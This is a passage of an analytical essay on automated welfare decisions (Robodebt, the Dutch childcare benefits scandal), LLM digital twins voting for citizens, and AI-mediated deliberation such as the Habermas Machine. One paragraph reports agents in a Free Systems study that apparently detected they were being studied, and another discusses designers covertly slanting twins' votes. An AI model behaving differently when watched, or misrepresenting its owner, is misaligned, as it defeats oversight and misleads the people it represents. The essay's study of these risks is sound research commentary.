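Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in July 2023. The documents she obtained also led to much larger compensation. In 2021 Bernard Murphy, a judge of the Federal Court of Australia, had approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of refunds. According to the summary in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), he held that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful. The royal commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. Two victims used them to challenge the settlement, alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was.

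In September 2025 the government signed a new settlement, with up to A$475 million in compensation and A$73.5 million for costs, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. People who had made repayments can take a fixed A$1,750 or try to prove larger losses. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to end in March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

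The government had expected the package of welfare checks that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily (2026) puts Robodebt's cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure almost exactly equals the withdrawn debts plus the two settlements, so nearly three-quarters of this "cost" seems to be money the government had no legal basis to claim.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

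Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority checked afterwards whether they had qualified. From 2013 it used a risk classification model to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a score between 0 and 1, and the highest-scoring ones went to an official.

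One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. Lawful residents could claim the benefit without it, so lacking it was not evidence of a false claim. But if officials had checked foreigners' applications more closely in the past, they would have found more mistakes in them, and a model trained on the results would flag even more foreigners for checking. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that using nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

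The score determined only who faced a check. The rule applied afterwards ruined families financially. If a parent could not document her full contribution to the childcare bill, the authority reclaimed the entire benefit for that year. For example, a parent might have a €12,000 bill and a €10,000 benefit, but proof of only €11,500 in payments. She would owe the full €10,000, whereas a rule that reduced the benefit in proportion to the undocumented costs would require her to repay about €417. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such cases, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. The authority also refused ordinary payment plans to parents whom it labelled deliberate or grossly negligent offenders.

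Many victims came to the authority's attention without the model. A fraud team that suspected certain childminding agencies stopped the benefits of all an agency's clients, including some 300 families in one case in 2014. Officials made those decisions themselves. Accounts that blame "the algorithm" for the whole scandal therefore overstate its role, though there seems to be no reliable count of how many victims the model selected.

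A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and also blamed ministers, parliament and the courts. Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the recovery organisation had recognised 43,753 of them as wronged, according to State Secretary Sandra Palmen's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). Recognised parents get at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. By then the government had paid just over €1.7 billion in main compensation, according to figures published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026).

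Parents with larger losses can claim more, and many are still waiting. The government has promised all of them an offer by the end of 2027. The foundation that handles many of the claims completes about 300 a month but would need to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The bill may also grow, because on 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the State liable for harm to a wronged parent's children. The ruling prompted parliamentary questions from van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

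### What a more capable system would have changed

Robodebt's error was in its averaging rule, and a more intelligent system could not have fixed it using the same annual income figure. Thirteen fortnights at A$2,000 and 26 at A$1,000 both come to A$26,000, so the total does not show how much someone earned in each fortnight. A capable AI could, however, have written to the employer, read bank statements and helped recipients to answer, at a small fraction of the cost of a compliance officer. The scheme's designers wanted to avoid paying for that work, so cheap AI would have removed much of their reason for averaging. Better data would have done the same without AI, such as the wage reports that Australian employers began sending to the tax office every payday in 2018.

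It is much less clear that AI would have stopped an agency that wanted to go ahead anyway. The department responsible for benefits policy already had a correct legal analysis in 2014, and a second one from an AI would have been just as easy to leave out of the Cabinet proposal. Placing the burden of proof on recipients was also a choice, and an AI told to treat their silence as an admission would have raised the debts faster.

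Leaving citizenship out of the Dutch model would have been an obvious improvement, but that alone does not make a model fair. In 2025 MIT Technology Review, with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reported on Smart Check, a model Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. The developers left out nationality, tested for bias and corrected the bias they found against migrants. In a live trial, the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often and was no better than caseworkers at finding problems, so the city dropped it. More capable models may do better, but greater accuracy could have made the Dutch scandal worse. A perfect detector would have found every parent with €500 of missing receipts, and each would have lost the full benefit under the all-or-nothing rule.

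Neither case depended on bribing an official, so an AI's indifference to money would not have helped. In Australia, the financial pressure came from the government's own budget. Holmes wrote that public servants went to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings, and an AI working towards the same savings target would face the same pressure in a different form.

### Who answered for the failures

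On Bovens's definition, holding the two governments to account required information, reasons and consequences. Citizens got very little information. Robodebt's debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients could not tell whether a debt was wrong, as UTS (2023), an Australian university, points out. Dutch parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* (2023) warns that true AI could be worse, because nobody might be able to follow its reasoning. The worry is fair, but Robodebt's method can be explained in one sentence and still stayed in use for four years. Officials obstructed accountability by concealing the legal problem, and it took a royal commission with the power to demand documents to uncover how.

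Some of the reasons officials gave were false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom Holmes had referred to the Commission. It found that Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary, engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017, and that Mark Withnell, a former general manager, did so by intentionally misleading officials preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. In the Netherlands, parents received reasons years late. Each parent in the recovery operation now has a personal case handler and receives a form that explains, year by year, what the authority did.

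The consequences fell mostly on taxpayers. The commission in Australia cleared the other four people, including Scott Morrison, the minister responsible in 2015 and later prime minister. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, because the powers it had used to obtain key admissions would also make those admissions inadmissible in a criminal trial.

The opposition politician Bill Shorten (2021) complained that the whole Dutch government had stepped down while no Australian minister had faced any sanction. The contrast is real but smaller than it sounds. Prime Minister Mark Rutte resigned two months before a scheduled election, and a year later he led a new government of the same four parties. Dutch prosecutors declined to pursue the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million, but one part of the state was paying another.

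Nobody in either country escaped blame by saying the software was at fault. Investigators could trace the decisions to particular people because people had written the rule, read the advice and signed the letters. They would have found fewer memos if a system had drafted its own rule.

Defenders of automation can reply that officials also make mistakes on a large scale, as the Dutch fraud team did, and that a computer's mistakes are easier to find and correct. The refunds support this argument. Robodebt used the same wrong formula for everybody, so the government could identify the affected debts once it admitted the error. It promised refunds in May 2020, and by the 2021 settlement it had returned A$707.9 million, about 94 percent of what it had collected. The Dutch recovery organisation, by contrast, had to reconstruct each family's history and needed until the end of 2025 to assess nearly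 all the applicants.

The comparison is somewhat too favourable to Robodebt, since Murphy described the work of identifying its debts as huge, and returning a payment is simpler than compensating someone for a lost home. Even so, uniform errors seem easier to reverse, though they reach far more people before they are corrected. At 20,000 files a year, the old compliance teams would have needed more than 40 years to open as many reviews as Robodebt planned for its first stage.

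### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review, plain-language explanations, rules that independent experts can examine, and a body to audit automated decisions. This is broader than the usual remedy of having a person check automated decisions before they reach citizens, which the lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, took to be the commission's key message. Australia has been slow to act on the recommendations. In March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026), in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, was still calling for stronger regulation. From 10 December 2026, a change to the Privacy Act will at least make agencies disclose in their privacy policies which significant decisions they automate. Terry Carney, in *Access to Welfare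 Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural reasons why governments build such schemes.

European law has gone further. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* notes that Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation protects people from decisions based "solely on automated processing". In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit check, the European Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. Britain loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows many more fully automated decisions, provided that people can contest them and obtain human intervention. The Act counts a decision as fully automated if it had no "meaningful human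 involvement", so whether these safeguards apply depends largely on what a reviewer has to do for the involvement to be meaningful.

Both scandals show that human review can be a weak safeguard. In a manual version of Robodebt in 2015, staff handled the cases but still calculated debts from the total pay the employer had reported when the recipient did not reply. Amnesty found that Dutch officials who reviewed high-risk applications received no information about why the model had flagged them, so they could check only the paperwork.

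Experiments have had mixed results when reviewers have evidence besides a prediction. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave Dutch participants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. Neither the two general samples nor the 1,345 civil servants followed the algorithm more than the expert. Participants in one general sample followed advice from either source more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype. The civil servants did not, possibly because the benefits scandal had just made them wary.

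*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points to a larger problem. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The participants were not public officials, and each saw only a few cases. But discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, so an auditor with the full log could notice it, while a reviewer who sees one file at a time has little chance of doing so.

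The Dutch recovery operation offers some evidence from real cases, although its reviewers were correcting past official decisions, not an algorithm's advice. A quick first check missed about 14,740 parents whom a fuller assessment later found to be victims, about a third of all those recognised. Palmen attributes the difference to more time, more information and more room for parents to tell their story. An independent committee then reviewed proposed rejections and disagreed with just over 3 percent of them in 2025. When people lodged objections themselves, 37 percent of the resulting decisions were at least partly in their favour. The two rates are not directly comparable, because people who object are more likely to have a good case and many objections concern other matters, such as the amount of an award. Still, parents know things about their own cases that are not in the file. Robodebt's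 designers made it harder for recipients to provide such information by leaving the telephone number off the letter.

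## Software agents that vote for citizens: augmented democracy and the Brazilian experiment

In Australia and the Netherlands, the state used the software. César Hidalgo, a Chilean physicist, has proposed giving each citizen their own software agent to vote on laws as that citizen would. He calls the idea augmented democracy and the agent a digital twin.

In the 2018 TED talk that introduced the proposal, Hidalgo described the elected representative as a bottleneck. Anyone who wants to capture a democracy need only capture the representatives or the way people choose them. Direct votes on every bill would remove the bottleneck, but nobody has the time. In a single two-year Congress, the American House of Representatives considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000. People ignore even much lighter duties. When Madrid let residents decide how to spend €30 million, only a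 few proposals received more than a few dozen votes.

### How a twin would vote

Hidalgo's *Augmented Democracy*, a set of questions and answers, describes how the system would work. A citizen gives her twin information by answering questionnaires or by connecting it to records of what she reads, buys and posts. She picks a prediction algorithm from a marketplace where anyone can offer one, and she can switch at any time. When a bill comes before parliament, the algorithm combines her data with information about the bill to predict her vote. If the prediction is wrong, she corrects it, and the twin learns from the correction. She can leave the twin on autopilot or have it ask her before every vote. The system then adds up all the twins' votes.

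Hidalgo wants the first systems to be unofficial, so that a university or newspaper could run one in an advisory role and compare its totals with parliament's vote. In the talk, he also described a future senate with as many members as there are citizens, and algorithms that write a bill designed to win a chosen level of support.

Voting bill by bill would let citizens choose policies separately. In an election, each voter must choose a party's whole programme, and the winning programme can contain policies that most voters reject. Suppose five voters care equally about three issues. Two agree with the Left party on everything. The other three each agree with the Right on two issues and with the Left on one, and that one issue is different for each of them. Those three vote for the Right, which wins by three to two. But on each issue, three of the five voters prefer the Left's position. Political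 scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox, and five accurate twins would avoid it by voting on each issue separately.

Unbundling might also weaken lobbying. Lobbyists need only 218 votes to pass a bill in the House of Representatives. If twins voted instead, lobbyists would have to change what millions of citizens want or find a way to influence their twins. But money can buy advertising that reaches millions of people, and as long as politicians write the bills, lobbyists can still influence the text and which bills come to a vote.

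### The experiment in Brazil

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, a website called Brazucracia showed volunteers pairs of policies and asked which they preferred. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices, or about 33 each. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested whether language models could predict those choices.

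The researchers fine-tuned six models of the time, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2, by training them further on examples from a random half of the participants. Each example described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning, and gave a pair of policies and the person's choice. The models then predicted the choices of the other half from their descriptions. LLaMA-2 was right 76.7 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon between 69 and 71 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

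Gudiño and colleagues compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing participants always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. They sorted the choices into four groups, by the participant's leaning and by whose proposal the participant chose. Across the six models and four groups, the models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants chose one of Lula's proposals, every model was right at least 80 percent of the time, against 71 percent for the rule. The models were also right 65 to 77 percent of the time when both proposals came from the same programme, where the rule makes no prediction.

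All three failures involved left-wing participants who chose one of Bolsonaro's proposals. Accuracy matters most for people who cross party lines like this if a twin is to improve on a party. The twins were also based only on demographic descriptions, so they would give the same answer for everyone who fits the same description. The experiment therefore shows that a handful of personal characteristics predicts more than a party label does, but this falls short of learning an individual's views.

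The group results look better. For each policy, the researchers calculated a win rate, the share of its pairings in which participants chose it. They measured how closely a small sample reproduced the win rates of all 267 participants using R², the square of the correlation, where 100 percent is a perfect match. A random 5 percent of participants, about 13 people, gave an R² of about 30 percent. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised it to about 75 percent. When the sample contained a quarter of the participants, adding predictions raised R² by only 7 to 10 points. The participants were volunteers on one website, so these results do not estimate what Brazilians as a whole want.

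### Why the same accuracy can give the opposite result

A vote total can be roughly right even though the twins get one vote in four wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. How well they cancel depends on whose votes the twins get wrong. Suppose 520 of 1,000 citizens favour a bill.

| | Twins wrong about 25% of both sides | Twins wrong about 30% of supporters and 20% of opponents |
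| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporters whose twins vote yes | 390 | 364 |
| Opponents whose twins vote yes | 120 | 96 |
| Total voting yes | **510 (51%)** | **460 (46%)** |
| Twins that vote as their owner would | 750 | 748 |

The bill passes in one case and fails in the other, although the twins are almost equally accurate overall. If *s* is the true share of supporters, and the twins are wrong about a fraction *a* of supporters and *b* of opponents, the share voting yes is *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*. As long as *a* and *b* are equal and below one half, the majority shrinks but stays on the same side. When they differ, the majority can flip. With 52 percent support and error rates that average 25 percent, this happens if *a* exceeds *b* by just over two percentage points.

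All six Brazilian models predicted left-wing participants better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one. If most of a bill's supporters were conservative, such twins would probably mispredict more supporters than opponents. The models' answers also sometimes depended on which policy came first in the pair, and in some cases they gave the same answer in both orders less than 70 percent of the time.

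An operator who knew *a* and *b* could correct the total with simple algebra, but to learn them he would have to ask a random sample of citizens how they would vote on that bill. A random sample of about 2,400 people already gives the overall result to within about two points, without any twins. Pollsters could ask different people about each bill, so nobody would have to follow thousands of bills. If the aim is only to find out what the public wants, ordinary polling is a serious alternative to augmented democracy. The case for twins would have to rest on what they do for the individual, who gets her own vote on every bill and can inspect that vote.

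### Twins with more to go on

The six models are now outdated, and researchers have since built twins from far more information about each person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers built twins from long interviews. They divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency when answering the same questions again two weeks later, so a score of 1 means that the twin matched the person's answers as closely as the person's own repeat answers did. On the General Social Survey, which covers American attitudes, the twins scored 0.83, or 0.86 with survey answers added. Twins built only from demographic information scored 0.74.

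A larger test was less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies, measuring 164 outcomes, with people who had already answered more than 500 questions. They also put the questions from the new studies to each person's twin.

| What the predictions used | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
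| A model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| A model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| A model with answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer is to its owner's on the answer scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. By this measure, the hundreds of extra answers made no improvement that the researchers could distinguish from chance. The correlation matters more for voting, because it shows whether a twin's answers reflect how its owner differs from other people. The extra answers did improve the correlation, but it remained weak. The twins were not very good at predicting averages either. Peng and colleagues estimate that the average answer of all the twins was about as reliable as the average answer of ten people.

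Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap between the two results. The earlier tests used well-known surveys and experiments that may have been in the models' training data, while Peng and colleagues included new material. Many of their outcomes were also unrelated to politics, and twins may do better where party and ideology explain much of how people answer. But a twin that succeeds for that reason votes like a typical member of its owner's group. It may therefore misrepresent the citizens on whom Hidalgo's case for unbundling depends, who are libertarian on some issues and progressive on others.

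Better engineering may help. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) reports that summarising a person's record barely reduced accuracy when the record was an interview but did reduce it when the record was a set of survey answers, which suggests that how developers organise the information matters as well as how much they have. Corrections from a twin's owner should help more. But people who ignore politics, whom augmented democracy is supposed to bring in, will make the fewest corrections, so their twins will probably be the most stereotyped.

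### Twins of Swiss parties

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a later doctoral dissertation by a co-author of the Brazilian study, extends the method from citizens to parties. A party usually announces a single position on a bill even if its members disagree. The dissertation tests whether software agents can write a joint statement that reflects more of the members' views.

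He built an agent for each of 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties, using parliamentary votes, speeches and party documents from 2003 to 2023. A language model turned each lawmaker's record into a network of linked documents, policies, votes and affected groups, which the agent could search. The test covered 12 measures put to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. Each agent was given its lawmaker's vote and wrote a position to match, so it did not have to predict the vote. Another model then drafted four joint statements, the agents rated them, and the model used their comments on the best one to write the next four. This process ran for five rounds.

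To score the statements, Gudiño-Rosero divided each party's lawmakers into factions by their voting records. He counted a faction as covered if its agents rated the statement at least 3.75 out of 5 on average. The table gives the number of measures on which the joint statements clearly covered more factions than the party's own press release. To check the agents, he compared their ratings of the press releases with ratings based on the same lawmakers' speeches about the measures, and the last column gives the results.

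| Party | Measures on which the agents' statements did better | Correlation between agents' and speech-based ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party (right-wing) | 7 of 11 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | – |

The contest favoured the agents' statements, because the drafter had received several rounds of comments from the same agents that graded its work. The parties' press officers got no such feedback and were writing to persuade voters. The low correlations are a bigger problem, because an agent that matches a lawmaker this loosely is a poor basis for judging whether a statement represents him. The Centre's nine out of ten therefore deserves less trust than the Social Democrats' ten out of twelve. When Gudiño-Rosero replaced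 the agents' records with transcripts of the lawmakers' speeches, the Liberals' result fell to three out of seven.

The weaker fit on the right resembles the Brazilian result. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservative attitudes may be more varied, or that right-wing speakers more often describe a situation while left-wing speakers demand a policy, and demands are easier to classify as support or opposition. He does not rule out a skew in the models' training data. Whatever the cause, the errors lean the same way in both countries, and such errors can flip a close vote. He also concedes that a statement in which every faction recognises itself may hide disagreements that voters need to see.

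### Agents as delegates

A delegate that follows politics for years and acts for its owner can go wrong in more ways than a twin that predicts a single vote. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, studies these failures at his lab, Free Systems. *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026) reports that he launched the lab to research AI and politics quickly enough to inform AI companies and governments.

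One danger is that a delegate's apparent views change as it works. Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* reports 3,680 sessions in which agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro summarised a technical document. A simulated manager quickly accepted the work of half the agents. It sent the other half's adequate work back five or six times without explaining what was wrong. All the agents then answered a political questionnaire. Those that had done the repetitive work expressed more doubt about the legitimacy of the system, by about 2 to 5 percent of the scale. Unequal pay and a rude manager made little difference. In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for later agents, and the notes passed on the shift even to agents whose own work was easy.

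Hall and his colleagues describe this as a kind of role-play and do not claim that the agents hold real convictions. They also warn that some of the models showed signs of detecting that they were in a study. The study measured answers to a questionnaire, and an agent with clear instructions from its owner might still vote as instructed. The finding matters for augmented democracy mainly because many twins would run on the same few models. If repetitive reading of bills made them all drift the same way, their errors would add up, and in the 52 percent example a small lean is enough. Designers could prevent much of this by starting each twin afresh for every bill, from a record of views and corrections that its owner has approved.

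An agent's sensitivity to the wording of a bill could be a more serious weakness. Hall had an AI recommend how to vote on shareholder proposals. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* reports that the AI matched professional advisers' recommendations quite well, but that small changes in a proposal's wording easily flipped its recommendations. JPMorgan is building a system to vote on $7 trillion of clients' assets, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* suggests that AI proxies may arrive in settings like this before they reach politics.

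Wording sways human voters too, but a lobbyist cannot test 500 versions of a bill on the electorate and then submit the one that does best. An open marketplace of algorithms, which lets auditors inspect them, would also let him run nearly the same test in private on simulated citizens. One remedy would be for each twin to read several paraphrases of a bill and consult its owner whenever its answers differ.

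Delegates may also be bad at making rules together. When Hall gave a group of agents different goals and asked them to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they achieved almost nothing of substance. Hidalgo's basic scheme avoids this problem because the twins only vote on bills that people have written, but the problem could arise in more ambitious versions where agents negotiate and amend bills. Hall thinks better design can solve it, and wants to experiment first in places where failure would do little harm, such as school board meetings.

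### "One Person, One Bot" and the power of designers

Hidalgo proposes starting with non-binding votes. In *One Person, One Bot* (2025), Liat Lavi of the Bezalel Academy of Arts and Design imagines the finished system, in which every citizen has an agent that votes on each piece of legislation, and each citizen decides how much freedom to give their agent. Lavi compares the agent to a lawyer, who serves a client's interests with expertise the client lacks.

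An agent can be accurate in predicting how a citizen would vote or in judging which vote would serve her best. Suppose a tenant supports a rent cap that would in fact lead her landlord to sell the flat. A twin that predicts her vote correctly would vote yes, while an agent that acts like her lawyer might vote no. Anyone can check the prediction by asking her. To check the second agent's judgement, she would have to understand the bill about as well as the agent does, so she depends much more on whoever designed the agent.

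Lavi would guard against populism by keeping constitutional rules that are hard to change. She answers privacy objections by saying that armies and banks already manage similar security risks, and that people now care less about keeping their politics secret. The second point overlooks that the secret ballot also stops people from selling their votes, because a buyer cannot check how they voted. Although the software itself cannot take a bribe, it could make its owner easier to bribe. A citizen who can see how her twin voted can also show the record to a buyer, or to an employer who insists on seeing it.

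Lavi is most troubled by the objection that powerful people would have to build the system and then hand their power over to it. Her only answer is a version of Pascal's wager: if nobody develops the model, it will never be used, whereas developing it creates at least a small chance that it will be. But the wager leaves out the possibility that a leader builds the system, keeps control of it and acquires a file on every citizen's political views.

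In *Could AI replace politicians?* (2025), the philosopher Ted Lechterman doubts that twins would remove representatives. He argues that the experts who design the algorithms would become "de facto kingmakers". The only legitimate way to give them that power would probably be a vote, so citizens would exchange one kind of representative for another.

Hidalgo replies that no single designer need be in charge. He would build the system as a protocol, like e-mail, which many organisations run and nobody owns. Citizens would store their data where they chose and change algorithms whenever they liked. Gudiño and colleagues add that competition among language models reduces the risk of capture but does not remove it, since each model still depends on a company, its investors or a government.

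Competition works only if customers can tell good products from bad ones. Checking every vote would defeat the purpose of having a twin, so a citizen will check a few and rely on the algorithm's reputation for the rest. A designer who wanted to favour one industry could make the twins vote accurately on abortion and immigration, where owners pay attention, and slant their votes on obscure tariff bills. Independent auditors could catch some of this by asking random users about obscure bills and comparing their answers with their twins' votes. Lechterman's objection seems right if there are no such audits. Audited designers would have less freedom than members of parliament, who can vote against their constituents' wishes and defend it as judgement.

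The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* raises the related objection that people get no further say in how a twin represents them once someone has built it from their data or a survey. This is true of the twins in most experiments, but it applies less to Hidalgo's design, which lets owners correct the twin, withdraw their data or replace the algorithm.

Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey in which 51 percent of Europeans, 40 percent of Americans and 31 percent of Britons supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. That support has been harder to find in elections. The AI candidate for mayor of Tama received about 4,000 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

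Lechterman's other objections would apply even if the twins made no mistakes. Professional politicians can gather expertise and strike bargains, and direct democracy may favour citizens with more education and free time. People also form and test their preferences by arguing with one another, and a system that only reads existing preferences leaves this out. Hidalgo agrees that most people are not ready to make complex political decisions. He hopes the twins' votes would start debates, for instance when they reject a bill that parliament has passed, and says a bill with too little support would have to go back for rewriting. This is plausible while the votes are unofficial and parliament still decides. If the votes became binding, a citizen whose twin had already voted would have less reason to join the debate.

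## AI that drafts common ground: the Habermas Machine and AI feedback to voters

A citizen whose digital twin votes for her may never hear the other side's arguments. Other tools leave the arguing and voting to people, and use AI to write down what a group agrees on, sort thousands of submissions to a consultation, or answer voters' questions. These uses are all advisory, but they can still steer people, because someone who reads an AI's account of a debate may come away with a different opinion.

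### Polis and vTaiwan

Software for finding agreement is older than today's language models. Polis, an open-source program, collects short statements about an issue, and participants agree with, disagree with or pass on each one. They cannot reply to one another, so they have little chance to quarrel. The program groups people who vote alike and picks out the statements that have support in every group.

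Polis became well known through vTaiwan, a consultation project that volunteers and officials in Taiwan set up after the student protests of 2014. In 2015 vTaiwan used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. Participants split into supporters and opponents of the company, but both groups backed some statements, and the government drew on these when it wrote new rules. By 2018 the organisers counted 26 national issues discussed through vTaiwan and said that more than 80 percent had led to government action, although the government never had to follow the results.

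Polis can find agreement only on statements that a participant has written. If nobody writes the compromise, nobody can vote for it.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a language model, the Habermas Machine, to write compromises. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on groups of about five people.

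Each person spends five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model reads the opinions and writes many candidate statements for the group. A second model, trained on people's earlier ratings, predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the leading ones. The members then rank these themselves. Each privately writes a critique of the winner, the models use the critiques to produce revised statements, and the group ranks those too. One question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to one another.

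The voting rule compares the candidate statements in pairs so that similar statements don't split the vote, since a language model often writes several versions of the same statement. Suppose three people favour a cautious yes and two favour no. The model writes one no and three versions of the yes, and each yes supporter prefers a different version. If only first choices counted, the no would win with two votes against one for each yes. In pairwise comparisons, every yes beats the no by three to two.

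### What the experiments found

The study included 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator, with some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. This is a modest win over amateurs, and the test left out the critique stage for the human mediators. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The machine's advantage in speed was more obvious, since it took seconds and people took several minutes.

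The machine also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of members who agreed with a position and the percentage who disagreed. Across 1,047 discussions, the gap grew by about eight points on average. A five-person group that moves from a 3–2 split to 4–1 widens its gap by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five groups. Groups that read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator showed no change. But an exploratory analysis found similar movement in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from having a good compromise text, whether a person or a machine writes it.

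Opinion moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but the revised statements gave the minority more weight than its share of the group. The minority made up 29 percent of a group on average and had 29 percent of the weight in the first statement, but 36 percent in the revised one, presumably because its members had more to criticise. In a real negotiation, this would give an organised interest a reason to object to every first draft.

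The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. It met for an hour a week over three weeks and covered nine questions. On five of them, opinion shifted in the same direction across the groups.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
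| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not move. The last three shifts in the table were statistically weaker than the first two. Every group used the machine, so the assembly cannot show whether people would have moved as far with a human mediator. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further when the machine's statements leaned towards one side, and found no significant relationship.

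### What nobody has tested

No law or budget depended on the participants' statements, so they had little reason to exaggerate, bluff or organise. The machine also cannot check facts, and the assembly left out the expert testimony that a normal one would include. If all five members of a group believe the same false statistic, it may well end up in the group statement. The experiments therefore provide a lot of evidence about whether people endorse a text, but very little about whether the policy in it would work.

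The groups were also small, with no more than five people rating the statements in each. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay by Tessler and others, concedes that in a large group the search for endorsement could produce short, bland statements. It proposes working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the text at every level. But if one resident in ten had the same objection, only one person at a typical table would hold it, and it could drop out of all 100 statements in the first round even though 100 people shared it.

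Most of the published work since 2024 appears to criticise the Habermas Machine or reuse its data rather than repeat the experiment. Gudiño-Rosero cites some success with related systems in dialogues between Israelis and Palestinians, where language models cut the work from months to hours and produced statements with 84 to 96 percent agreement. However, people who join a peace dialogue are probably more willing to agree than most people.

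Some critics object to the goal of reaching agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be steered towards consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may undermine people's freedom to reason for themselves. Palomo Hernández adds that the system's training data, target and voting rule all reflect somebody's idea of what deliberation is for. The 2026 essay replies that common ground means only what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, and that a mediator could just as well write "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". That reply works well when the discussion feeds into a later vote, but less well if a ministry uses the statement and leaves out the disagreement.

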